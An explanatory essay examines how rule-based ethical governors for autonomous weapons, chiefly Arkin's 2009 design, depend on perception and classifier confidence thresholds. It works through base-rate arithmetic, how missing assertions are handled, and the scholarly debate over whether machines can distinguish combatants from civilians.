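# Perception and Situation Classification in Rule-Based Ethical Governors

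## What a rule-based ethical governor is and where its facts come from

A rule-based ethical governor is a software component that checks a machine's proposed action against explicit rules, then permits, changes or blocks it. The idea developed around armed robots, for which the rules come from the law of war and from rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues described an early and much-cited design in 2009. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a paper that proposes a successor, traces the work that followed. Winfield and colleagues proposed an engine that filters candidate actions by simulating their outcomes, Dennis and colleagues provided ways to formally verify a governor's decisions, and the newest architectures combine learned components with symbolic rules.

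A program can store the rule "do not fire on noncombatants" in one line and apply it without error. But a camera supplies only a grid of brightness values, so another part of the machine has to classify a patch of that grid as a person, and that person as a noncombatant, before the rule applies. If that part gets the label wrong, the governor can work exactly as designed while the weapon kills someone the rule protects. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) raises this problem against Arkin's governor, arguing that classification in context comes before any decision under the coded rules, so someone has to explain how the machine will classify correctly.

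### From sensor to action

Suppose an armed drone's camera records a man standing on a road with a long object on his shoulder. A detector marks the region of the image that probably contains a person, and a classifier gives that region a label, such as "combatant", and a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the software treats the statement "this person is a combatant" as true. A statement that a rule needs judged true or false is called a predicate. The governor then applies its rules to the predicates and either releases the weapon or holds it.

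Sensor data leads to a detection, then a label, a predicate, a rule check and finally an action, so the rules apply only at the second-to-last step. Situation classification covers everything that turns raw data into predicates. Besides camera images, it can use a map of hospitals, which may be out of date, or an intelligence report.

If the long object is actually a shovel, the rule check will not reveal the mistake. The governor receives "combatant: true" whether the man is carrying a shovel or a rocket launcher, so it reaches the same verdict. Newer designs also depend on the observations they are given. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes an architecture in which a symbolic moral module takes observations as input and uses "reason rules" to map them to guidance, while a separate guard checks each proposed action against the permitted types of action.

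The usual formal language for such rules is deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) shows how to define the other notions in terms of obligation. If O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", then *p* is forbidden when its negation is obligatory (O¬*p*), and permitted when its negation is not obligatory (¬O¬*p*). On the traditional scheme, every proposition is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. The scheme holds only if obligations never conflict. This constrains how rules for a weapon can be written, because an order to destroy every launcher conflicts with a ban on strikes near hospitals when a launcher is parked beside a hospital. Unlike necessity, obligation does not imply truth, so *p* does not follow from "it is obligatory that *p*". People break obligations, and so could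 a machine, which is why the design needs a component that enforces the verdict.

The opening rule can be written with predicates: for every *x*, if Noncombatant(*x*), then firing at *x* is forbidden. The truth value of Noncombatant(*x*) has to come from outside the logic, which only determines what follows from that value.

The wording of a rule can also change the outcome when the classifier returns no usable label. The rules "firing at *x* is forbidden if *x* is a noncombatant" and "firing at *x* is forbidden unless *x* is a combatant" are equivalent if everyone is one or the other. But many rule systems treat a statement as false unless it has been established. Without a label, such a system has established neither that *x* is a noncombatant nor that *x* is a combatant, so it raises no objection under the first rule and blocks the shot under the second.

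### Labels, confidence values and thresholds

A learned classifier is a program, these days usually a neural network, that is trained on examples rather than given a written description of what a combatant looks like. Its makers collected images, had people label them, and adjusted the network's internal weights until its outputs mostly agreed with the labels. In a common design, the network gives each label a raw score. A formula called softmax then raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 2.0 for "combatant", 1.0 for "civilian" and 0.1 for "medic" become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the software reports "combatant" with a confidence value of 0.66.

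The three values always add up to one, whatever is in front of the camera. If a scarecrow reaches this classifier, the network still divides that total among combatant, civilian and medic, because it has no other label to give. The arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that labels with a value of 0.66 are right 66 times in 100, a property engineers call calibration. They have to measure it on test images, and a good result may not hold in a different season or country, or with a different camera.

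A threshold turns the confidence value into a yes or a no. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the ethical performance of autonomous systems, gives a worked example in which a drone has to spot vehicles. A detection counts only if its confidence is at least 0.35, and the drone passes if it makes such a detection in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is in view. A drone can therefore pass even if it misses the vehicle in 49 frames out of 100. These thresholds are for scoring a simulated search and are not proposed as settings for a weapon, but they show how much a person decides by choosing two numbers.

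*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) sets up a synthetic case in which the rules of engagement let a weapon act only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets with high confidence. Even when the rules themselves require certainty, someone still has to decide what counts as high. Once a value clears that threshold, the calculation no longer includes the remaining uncertainty unless the designers carry it forward. With a threshold of 0.6, a confidence of 0.66 and a confidence of 0.99 both reach the governor as "true".

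A false positive is a person or object that the system labels as a target but that is not a lawful one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article defending the lawfulness of many autonomous weapons, gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that selects its own targets and may engage civilian heavy-construction vehicles because they match its target profile.

A missed protection is a failure to register something that should block an attack. For example, a classifier might keep labelling a soldier "combatant" after he has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The label is correct, because he still belongs to an enemy army, but the system has failed to add a second label, "surrendering". A missed protection can therefore occur even when every label the system produces is true, which makes it harder to spot afterwards than a false label. The synthetic case above could lead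 to one. Its scenario states that neither onboard sensors nor outside intelligence has detected civilians in the area. A predicate that turns this into "there are no civilians in the area" ignores the possibility that civilians are present but undetected.

Requiring high confidence in a label is cautious if the label permits an attack, but reckless if it prevents one. Raising the threshold for "combatant" reduces false positives, though the governor will also miss more real combatants. If the threshold for "surrendering" is raised, the governor will miss more real surrenders and fail to protect those people.

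The number of false positives also depends on who is around, so a classifier's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a governor will let through. For example, a classifier might correctly label 95% of combatants and wrongly label 5% of civilians as combatants. In a town of 1,000 people, 20 of them combatants, it would flag 19 combatants and 49 civilians, so about 72% of the people it labels "combatant" would be civilians. Over a trench line with no civilians, the same classifier would make no such errors.

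### The law behind the rules

The cases use legal rules from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

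Article 50(1) defines a civilian negatively, as any person outside certain listed categories, chiefly members of the armed forces. For conflicts that are not between states, the ICRC's *Civilian person*, an entry in its casebook on the law of war, similarly defines civilians as those who belong neither to the state's armed forces nor to an organised armed group. This makes training images hard to assemble, because civilians have no common feature for a network to learn. Combatants differ from civilians in belonging to an organisation under a responsible command, and a camera can at best record signs of membership, such as a uniform.

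The same paragraph requires an attacker who cannot be sure of someone's status to treat that person as a civilian. Article 52(3) makes a similar presumption for places such as houses, schools and places of worship when their military use is in doubt. For a governor, the presumption supports the second wording above, which forbids firing unless the person is a combatant. The Protocol attaches no number to "doubt", so anyone who sets the threshold at 0.6 or 0.9 is giving a legal term a numerical value, whether or not they think of it that way.

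Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat (out of the fight). A person is hors de combat if he is in the power of the enemy, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided that he abstains from any hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection covers anyone who is recognised as hors de combat and anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such, so failing to notice a surrender does not excuse an attacker who should have noticed it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that those carrying out an attack must either be able to recognise incapacity or operate under limits that prevent an attack unless the enemy is clearly not incapacitated. A system without a reliable label for incapacity must therefore hold fire when it has no information about whether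 the enemy is incapacitated.

"Noncombatant" in the opening rule stands for several predicates. It covers civilians, people who are hors de combat, and medical personnel and chaplains, whom Article 43 does not count as combatants even though they serve in the armed forces. Each predicate requires different evidence and can be misjudged in different ways.

### Which link failed

Which link failed when the rule check was correct but the outcome was wrong? An outcome is wrong here if the machine struck, or would have struck, a person or thing that the rules exist to protect, even if no one broke the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the possibility of hitting civilian objects by mistake does not make a weapon unlawful, and that lawfulness depends on where and how commanders use it. Even if that is right, we still need to know why the bulldozer was hit.

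The case of the man beside the road can go wrong in four ways. The sensor data may have been too poor for any classifier to tell a shovel from a rifle, because from that height both appear as the same few dark pixels. Or the image may have been good enough for any person to see a shovel, but the classifier still produced the wrong label. If he is a villager carrying ammunition to a group of fighters, everybody may agree about what he is doing and still disagree about whether he loses his protection, because the legal term has no settled application to his case (philosophers call this open texture). Finally, every label may be right but the rule wrong or missing, as when the classifier correctly returns "medic" and nobody has written a rule about medics.

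In simulation, testers can separate these possibilities fairly simply by replacing the machine's labels with the true ones and running the case again. Diller and colleagues built this into their benchmark, where a simulated vision module can replace the real one and deliver either perfect information or information degraded by a chosen amount. If the action is right with true labels, the fault lay before the rule check, and if it is still wrong, the rules are suspect. To tell bad data from a bad label, testers can give a competent person the same sensor data and see whether they do any better. Testers can recognize the open-textured case because they cannot agree on which label is true, and so have no true label to substitute.

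Investigators can't rerun a real accident, so they depend on what the machine recorded. Diller and colleagues therefore have their system log its perception outputs separately from its decisions, so that an analyst can tell whether perception, reasoning or both failed.

Misdiagnosing the cause of a bad action can also lead to the wrong repair. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* describes an architecture in which an outside moral adviser responds to a bad action by naming the type of action the machine should have taken and giving a reason. The system then uses that feedback to update its moral reasoning. This repair is sensible when the reasoning was at fault. But if the machine held fire on a tank because its classifier labeled the tank an ambulance, the same repair would teach the machine a worse rule about ambulances and leave the classifier unchanged.

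## Arkin's ethical governor and the path of a perception error through it

Arkin's governor is useful for tracing how a wrong label can lead to the use of a weapon, because its developers published the data structures, the algorithm and two worked missions. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan built the prototype with funding from the US Army Research Office and described it in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and requires what they call "a second opinion" before any lethal action.

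The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Watt's device turned with the engine's shaft, so it responded to the engine's actual speed. The ethical governor instead responds to a description of the situation that other software produces.

### The parts and the algorithm

The robot's behavioral controller proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a group of soldiers. An evidence generator converts the proposal, sensor data, mission orders and outside intelligence into logical assertions such as "Target Within Killzone". It stores these on a shared evidence blackboard and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action. A constraint interpreter then checks the active rules against the assertions. In the prototype, the interpreter is a logic program written in Lisp.

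The rules sit in two databases. Long-term memory holds the law of war, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation, and it carries a description, a legal origin, an on/off flag and a logical form. The ban on attacking cultural property has this form:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means the system has identified the target with enough certainty. The ban blocks an attack when both halves of its condition are true. Changing long-term memory requires two-key permission, but the report describes no such requirement for the assertions, which change with the sensor data.

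The algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. It then makes four checks in order:

1. Has the system sufficiently discriminated the target? If not, the robot does not fire.
2. Is every active prohibition false? If even one is true, the governor suppresses the attack, reports which rule blocked it and asks for a new plan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
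3. Is at least one obligation to engage true? If none is, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. Is there a proportionate way to attack? A collateral damage estimator searches for one.

The lethality permitter, which controls access to the weapons, lets the action through only after these checks pass. The third check makes the design stricter than the law, since the robot may fire only where its orders require it to.

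For the fourth check, the estimator starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the others, and keeps the least harmful one. If the harm is too great for the importance of the target, or no position is lawful, it tries a less effective weapon. Importance is rated from 1 to 5. The governor permits no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5.

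The prototype's weapon table lists a GBU-12 bomb as 90% effective against a small convoy, with a 2,000-foot radius for harm to noncombatants. It lists a chain gun as 2% effective, with a one-foot radius. Arkin and colleagues make clear that these values are hypothetical. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) added an explicit branch to the algorithm for holding fire when the search fails. In 2009, this step appeared only in the text around the listing.

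### Certainty, thresholds and a major assumption

The first check accounts for uncertainty. For each relevant object, the perceptual system must output a pair (*p*, λ), where *p* is a class such as "combatant" and λ is a measure of certainty. Each class has a threshold τ, set before the mission. If τ for combatants is 0.90, a reading of (combatant, 0.85) leaves the target ineligible for attack. Arkin and colleagues suggest that the robot could then use tactics that raise its certainty, which might mean circling for a better view.

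Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe a similar habit among lawyers, whose abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a particular threshold. The 2009 design at least lets the threshold vary with the mission, but it includes no method for choosing the number. It also leaves open how the governor should combine λ with outside intelligence, with the methods "yet to be determined but likely probabilistic".

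The design depends on accurate target discrimination "with associated uncertainty measures" despite the fog of war, and Arkin and colleagues call the claim that machines can achieve this "a major assumption of this research". The uncertainty measures must also be well calibrated, because comparing a poorly calibrated λ with τ is of little use to the governor.

In 2012 Arkin and colleagues kept the assumption but added that such discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They still expected machines to outdo people eventually because of faster processing, a broader range of sensors and networks that supply more viewpoints than a person could take in. In his chapter of *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2017), Arkin gave as a further reason that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire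 when it is unsure of a target. He thought ethical autonomy might become feasible in battle in a decade or two.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow dispute this optimism. Spiegel, also a critic, grants that machines already classify far better than most experts in some areas of medicine, such as radiology. But a radiology program, unlike a drone, receives scans made under fairly standard conditions and can often be checked later against a biopsy.

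Arkin's point about self-protection applies well to the first check, because the robot can wait when its certainty is low. It applies much less to the second check, where the governor holds fire only if it has registered a hospital, a cemetery or a surrender.

### The two simulated missions

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A fixed-wing drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs follows a set path over two kill zones, the areas in which it may attack. It is authorized to engage groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The controller proposes an attack on every enemy target it identifies, so only the governor can prevent an attack.

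In the first scenario, which the 2012 paper describes as loosely modelled on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The evidence generator marks four statements as true: the target is in the kill zone, the system has discriminated it, it is near a cultural landmark, and it is a muster (a gathering of troops). The cultural-property ban evaluates to true, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason.

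In the second scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the estimator searches for a way to attack. It rejects release positions from which a GBU-12 bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and eventually finds one that spares both. A bomb released there might still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor accepts the position because the target is important enough to allow limited collateral damage.

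These runs tested the order of the checks, the suppression of a forbidden attack and the search for a less harmful one, but not perception. In both, the drone had discriminated its target with confidence, and the protected places were already available to the governor as facts. Neither run included a false label, a missing landmark or a certainty value close to its threshold. This was a sensible start for a first prototype of a rule checker, but success in these scenarios is not evidence that the governor would protect a real cemetery.

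The second scenario also shows that the last check depends heavily on perception. The estimator needs data on how many people live in the building and whether anyone is in the taxi. If the system wrongly classified the apartment building as derelict, the search would give much less weight to avoiding it.

A wrong label on the target itself also affects the proportionality check. Suppose the "convoy" is three aid trucks that the classifier labels as enemy vehicles with a λ of 0.93. Arkin and colleagues define collateral damage as noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property. The drivers count as combatants, so their deaths don't count as collateral damage. The proportionality check therefore doesn't catch the mistake and only finds the best way to hit the trucks without harming anyone else.

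### A cemetery that nobody recognises

In a variant of the funeral scenario, the cemetery is a field with a few low, unmarked stones. The mission map omits it and the classifier labels it as pasture, so the evidence generator writes three of its four assertions and leaves out the one about a cultural landmark.

The report doesn't specify how the interpreter treats a missing assertion, though the outcome depends on it. But the evidence generator posts its assertions and the interpreter matches them to the logical forms, which implies that a missing assertion counts as false. If so, the cultural-property ban becomes "true AND false", which is false, so the ban does not apply and the target, having passed the first check, also passes the second.

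If the orders require the drone to engage musters, as they required it to engage convoys in the other scenario, the target passes the third check too. The fourth check goes through the prohibitions again for each release position, but it uses the same blackboard, so it makes the same omission. The lethality permitter then releases the weapon. Every part of the governor has worked as designed, and a proof that the interpreter applies its rules correctly would still hold.

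The human commander may also not learn that anything went wrong, because the governor sends its warning when it suppresses an attack, and in this case it has not suppressed one.

The same thing can happen even if the classifier labels the site a cemetery, but with too little confidence. If it returns (cemetery, 0.55) and the threshold for cemeteries is 0.80, no assertion reaches the blackboard, so the interpreter receives the same input it would over an empty field.

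Missing information doesn't always let an attack through in this design. If no assertion states that the system has discriminated the target, the first check blocks the attack, and if no obligation is true, the third check blocks it. The prohibitions are the weak point, but even there the outcome depends on wording, as with the two versions of the noncombatant rule. The prototype also forbids attacks outside the mission boundaries. A missing assertion blocks the attack if a programmer writes that ban as "NOT TargetWithinKillzone", but lets it through if the programmer writes it as "TargetOutsideKillzone".

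The 2012 paper adds an "ethical adaptor" that could detect the mistake after a strike by comparing the damage the governor predicted with the damage observed. The adaptor raises a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt when *d* − *d̂* > *t*, where *d* is the observed damage of some type, *d̂* the prediction and *t* a tolerance. They do not suggest that the robot feels anything. As the number grows, the adaptor disables the weapons in stages, starting with the most destructive.

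In their example, a drone drops a bomb after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground forces then report two dead noncombatants, and the drone's own sensors detect a badly damaged civilian building. A report like that could expose the mistake about the aid trucks. The unrecognised cemetery is harder to catch, because the adaptor compares casualties and structural damage. If the strike killed only enemy soldiers and damaged no building, the comparison would show nothing wrong, and the guilt value would rise only if a person criticised the attack. Even when the adaptor reacts, it takes away weapons but doesn't change the classifier, so the drone could mislabel the next aid convoy in the same way and attack it with a smaller missile.

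### Letting "unknown" block an attack

An obvious repair is to treat missing information as unknown instead of false. Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic fits this case well. It orders the values as false, unknown, true, and gives "A AND B" the lower of the values of A and B. If the system has discriminated the target but has no information about landmarks, the cultural-property ban becomes "true AND unknown", which is unknown. The governor can then require every prohibition to be definitely false before it goes on to the third check.

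| Information about a nearby landmark | Missing counts as false | Unknown blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A landmark is present | Attack blocked | Attack blocked |
| No information | Attack passes this check | Attack blocked |
| Evidence rules out a landmark | Attack passes this check | Attack passes this check |

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets out a similar policy in ordinary language, as rules for a language model that helps run a military checkpoint. The system has to identify unknown people and vehicles before it escalates, and must default to defensive monitoring if their intent is ambiguous. If it suspects that noncombatants are present, it may only observe and report.

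Waiting does fairly little harm at a checkpoint, where a guard can ask a driver to stop. It does more harm when a drone has a few minutes of fuel left or is supporting troops under fire. The rule also requires evidence that every protected category is absent. Suppose there are ten categories and the system can rule out each one in 90% of lawful attacks. If these successes are independent, it can rule out all ten only 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), so it blocks about two lawful attacks in three. At 99% per category, it would still block about one in ten.

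An army may not tolerate a cautious ban for long. In the 2009 design, operators also use the on/off flag attached to each rule for overrides, so a frustrated commander can easily switch the ban off.

The third value also needs a threshold, because someone has to decide how much evidence rules out a cemetery. If the classifier labels the field "pasture" with a confidence of 0.97, the system will probably conclude that there is no cemetery rather than return "unknown". The repair helps when a map is missing or cloud hides the ground, but does little about confident mistakes. It seems worthwhile for large, fixed sites such as hospitals, where a good map can settle most cases quickly. It would be much less practical for funerals, which can take place anywhere.

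### Rare combatants and misleading confidence

The first check already requires positive evidence, so its typical error is a false positive, as in the earlier example of the town with 1,000 people and 20 combatants.

A better classifier in the same town might still find 95% of combatants but mislabel only 1% of civilians instead of 5%. It would correctly flag 19 of the 20 combatants and wrongly flag about 10 of the 980 civilians. About a third of the people it labels "combatant" would therefore be civilians.

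Requiring a high certainty value λ does not solve the problem, because λ depends on the mix of examples that the engineers used to calibrate it. Suppose their test set was half combatants and half civilians, and exactly 95% of detections with a λ of 0.95 were combatants. The value is perfectly calibrated for that test set, but the town has a different mix, so the share of combatants among detections with the same λ could be quite different there.

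The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. In the balanced test set, the odds before looking at the image were 1 to 1, so the image multiplied the odds by 19. In the town, the starting odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 49, a probability of 19/68, or about 28%, so a person whom the system labels "combatant" with a certainty of 0.95 is more likely to be a civilian.

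The same reading leads to very different probabilities in different places:

| Share of combatants in the area | Chance that a reading of 0.95 is a combatant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 0.2% | 4% |

This assumes that combatants and civilians look the same to the classifier in the town as they did in the test set, and that only their numbers differ.

The 28% is lower than the earlier figure, where about two-thirds of the flagged people were combatants, because the earlier figure is an average over everyone the classifier flags, including the clearest cases. The average flag in that example multiplies the odds by 95 (95% divided by 1%), and a reading of exactly 0.95 is weaker evidence than that. If τ is 0.95, the targets that barely clear it are the most likely to be mistakes.

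Raising τ helps, but it has to be very high. In the town, 95% certainty requires final odds of 19 to 1, so the image would have to multiply the starting odds of 1 to 49 by 931. On the balanced scale, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.999. Neural networks do produce values like 0.999, but showing that those values are accurate takes a very large number of test images, since errors at that level should occur only about once in a thousand.

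The 2009 design allows for a correction. The threshold τ varies with the mission, so someone could set it higher for a town than for a trench line. The step that combines λ with outside intelligence could also include an estimate of how many combatants are present. But someone has to supply this estimate, and intelligence about a town may be out of date or exaggerated. A drone can also cross from the trenches to the town in a few minutes, while τ stays at the value set before takeoff.

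In defense of autonomous weapons, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics who call them unreliable treat reliability as a simple measure. The arithmetic supports this objection, but it equally undermines a manufacturer's claim that one accuracy figure proves a weapon can distinguish combatants from civilians.

### Whether later designs keep the assumption

Most of the later work keeps the assumption in some form. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* assumes that its weapon has a "trusted target recognition" subsystem and concentrates on how to weigh military advantage against proportionality. It also assumes that target classification has a precision of 85%, meaning that 85% of what it flags is a real target, and a recall of 75%, meaning that it finds 75% of the real targets. For non-targets, the assumed precision is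 95% and the recall 92%.

The base-rate problem applies to these figures. If a single classifier produced them, its 92% recall for non-targets means that it wrongly flags the other 8% as targets. With 75% recall for targets, its precision is 85% only if about 38% of the objects in view are real targets. If only 2% are, its precision drops to about 16%. The paper uses the figures only to set up an example, but they show how easily a number that depends on the surroundings can be treated as a fixed property of the weapon.

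*Mechanical Conscience* replaces yes-or-no rules with a continuous penalty, and the dependence on perception survives the change. Its filter looks for the action *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*_base‖² + η Ψ(*x̂*, *u*)

Here *u*_base is the action the robot originally proposed, *x̂* is the estimated state of the world, Ψ measures how badly an action violates the norms, and η sets the strength of the correction. If *x̂* contains no cemetery and the proposed attack violates no other norm, Ψ is zero for that attack. The first term is also zero when *u* equals *u*_base, and the total can't be negative, so the filter returns the original attack unchanged. The framework also aims to account for uncertainty about the state, which could help if the estimate includes some uncertainty about what the field is, but not if it classifies the field as a pasture with high confidence.

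*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a more recent paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, returns to the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. Some of the co-authors are from Lockheed Martin, and the US defence research agency DARPA funded the work. The drone has still "discriminated" the convoy before the ethical problem begins, but the researchers now plan to simulate many variants of the mission and score target sensing as well as the drone's reasoning about context and engagement.

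The benchmark by Diller and colleagues, which can use perfect or degraded labels, can do part of this. In their demonstration, a drone searches for assets such as a mobile radar and reports them, but never decides whether to fire. If someone ran the 2009 convoy mission through the same procedure, the run with perfect labels would largely repeat the original demonstration, and the run with degraded labels would measure for the first time how often the hospital survives when the drone has to detect it.

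## The dispute over whether machines can tell combatants from civilians

The governor's dependence on perception drew criticism long before anyone built a benchmark to measure it. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) called the governor a "back-end system" because it relies entirely on information from other systems that had yet to be developed. It has no camera, so it can't tell an elderly woman in a wheelchair from a tank unless another program has already distinguished them.

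Arkin could accept most of this, since he and his colleagues had called accurate discrimination a major assumption of their work. He and Sharkey disagree about whether machines will ever discriminate accurately. Sharkey overstates one point when he writes that the governor has no inference engine. The 2009 prototype draws logical inferences, but only from assertions that other software has posted.

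Sharkey also distrusts the names programmers give to parts of such systems. He cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who called names like UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes for. McDermott suggested naming the part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood anything. Sharkey uses this argument against Arkin's guilt variable, which he compares to a thermostat, but it applies equally to the predicate TargetDiscriminated. Renaming that predicate G0034 would not change the governor's verdicts, because the rule checker does not use the name's meaning.

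### The radar on the school roof

Sharkey's best example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack). When it detects a radar signal, it checks a database and dives on the radar if it isn't friendly. Sharkey grants that this is a weak form of discrimination. But the Harpy can't distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

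The Harpy may label every radar correctly and still hit a school that has a radar on its roof. A better radar detector would not prevent this missed protection, because the radar signal carries no information about the building underneath. The weapon would need a camera or a reliable map, and a way to infer that a building with a playground and a row of small bicycles is probably a school.

That last ability is part of what Sharkey called battlefield awareness, or common-sense reasoning about what is going on. He listed it as one of three things that robots lack, along with adequate sensing and a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. A robot that could tell a uniform from ordinary clothes would still lack this awareness. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable", meaning that no practical amount of computing would achieve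 it. He offered no proof, and he allowed in a footnote that some unforeseen event could change his mind.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave a fuller argument in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing paper for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. She starts from how soldiers follow rules. An order such as "attack only combatants" leaves out most of what a soldier needs to know to obey it. He has to recognise that the order covers his situation. Adding another rule doesn't remove this need, because he must also recognise when that rule applies. For people this vagueness is useful, since nobody can list the conditions of a battle in advance. A machine's designers, she argues, must specify those conditions unambiguously, and the enemy will be working hard to defeat whatever they specify.

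Suchman borrows a distinction from the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the software for the US missile defence programme of the 1980s. Engineers can check whether a program carries out its specification, but simulations can't show whether the system correctly identifies when the specification applies. Showing that requires repeated trials in realistic conditions or experience of the system in use, and Suchman thinks neither is possible for complex lethal weapons. Arkin's two simulated missions are a good example, since they tested the rule check but not perception.

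Suchman's point about specification has less force against a learned classifier, because engineers supply examples instead of writing down the conditions for the label "combatant". She anticipates this and replies that learning programs still need data in a fixed format, whereas the world is open-ended. That was a fair description of most classifiers in 2016, but some current models accept almost any photograph and describe it in ordinary sentences, so the fixed format is less of an obstacle now. Her point about testing holds up better. These models can misdescribe any scene, and someone still has to find out how often they do so in a town where nobody has tested them.

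### Settings where recognition is easier

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) takes a position between Arkin's and Sharkey's. He agrees that a governor does nothing to solve object identification. A drone doing the work that Predators did in Afghanistan would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving, from many angles and in all kinds of light. It would also have to find and count unarmed people, including children, to judge whom an attack would endanger.

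A machine that recognised rifles perfectly would still need to understand context to identify lawful targets. In many conflict areas men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Decommissioned tanks stand in playgrounds, and a neutral country's warship may be passing through enemy waters. The relevant context is often political, and Sparrow thinks it will be extremely hard to program machines to assess it.

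How hard it is to tell combatants from civilians depends heavily on the setting. Few civilians travel underwater, so there are few civilian targets that an anti-submarine weapon could hit by mistake. Sparrow also counts air-to-air combat, attacks on enemy artillery and the suppression of air defences among the easier settings. Tanks, and to a lesser extent warships, have distinctive shapes and distinctive radar and infrared signatures. Sparrow thought that existing systems could already distinguish military from civilian objects in these settings, and that the claim that machines never will "simply looks false".

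The base-rate arithmetic supports him. In the town, the classifier that flagged 95% of combatants and 5% of civilians was wrong about 72% of the people it flagged. Suppose a weapon has the same error rates in a patch of sea where 90 of every 100 underwater contacts are enemy submarines. It would flag about 86 of every 100 contacts, and more than 99% of those flags would be correct, because only 10 contacts could be false positives.

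The Harpy also suppresses air defences, so Sharkey's example of failure comes from one of the settings Sparrow considers easier. Both have a point, because a weapon can easily recognise the radar but not the school. Sparrow accepts that a weapon must also detect civilians who might be harmed. He suggests confining it to a "kill box", an area where commanders can be confident that destroying any military object would be justified. This is sensible, but it leaves the hard part to the people who draw the box, who must know that it contains no school for as long as the weapon is in the air.

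A kill box also does little to protect enemies who can no longer fight. A warship that has lost its guns, or that needs its whole crew to stay afloat, may look the same on radar as one that is about to fire. Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons could be reliable against ships, tanks and aircraft in a defined area, but are unlikely to be ethical against insurgents or infantry in towns for the foreseeable future. He still favours a ban because he thinks killing by machine fails to respect the enemy's humanity, an objection that would apply even if machines classified every target correctly.

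### Asking a person when the machine is unsure

Designers could instead have the weapon contact a human operator whenever it meets a case it can't resolve. Sparrow objects that waiting for an answer gives up the weapon's speed and its ability to work without a radio link, which are two of the main reasons for building an autonomous weapon. His deeper objection is that a machine needs good judgment to know when it needs help, so if we can't trust it to judge a case, we can't trust it to recognize that the case is hard.

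He makes this argument about ethical questions, and it is strongest there because noticing that a case is morally difficult takes much the same understanding as resolving it. It goes too far when applied to labels, because a classifier can be mediocre overall and still make most of its mistakes among its low-confidence answers. Suppose it labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong, and 80 of those mistakes are among the 200 vehicles with the lowest confidence values. If a person reviews those 200 and corrects the errors, 20 mistakes remain. Engineers can use test data to check whether errors are concentrated this way before they rely on the confidence values.

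The remaining 20 are mistakes the classifier made with high confidence, so nobody will review them. In an unfamiliar place there may be many more. If only 30 of the 100 mistakes are among the low-confidence cases, the same review leaves 70. The machine can't signal this problem because its confidence values are themselves wrong. Asking a person is still worthwhile when the radio link and the available time allow it, but operators shouldn't assume they are seeing all the hard cases.

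### Measuring robots against soldiers

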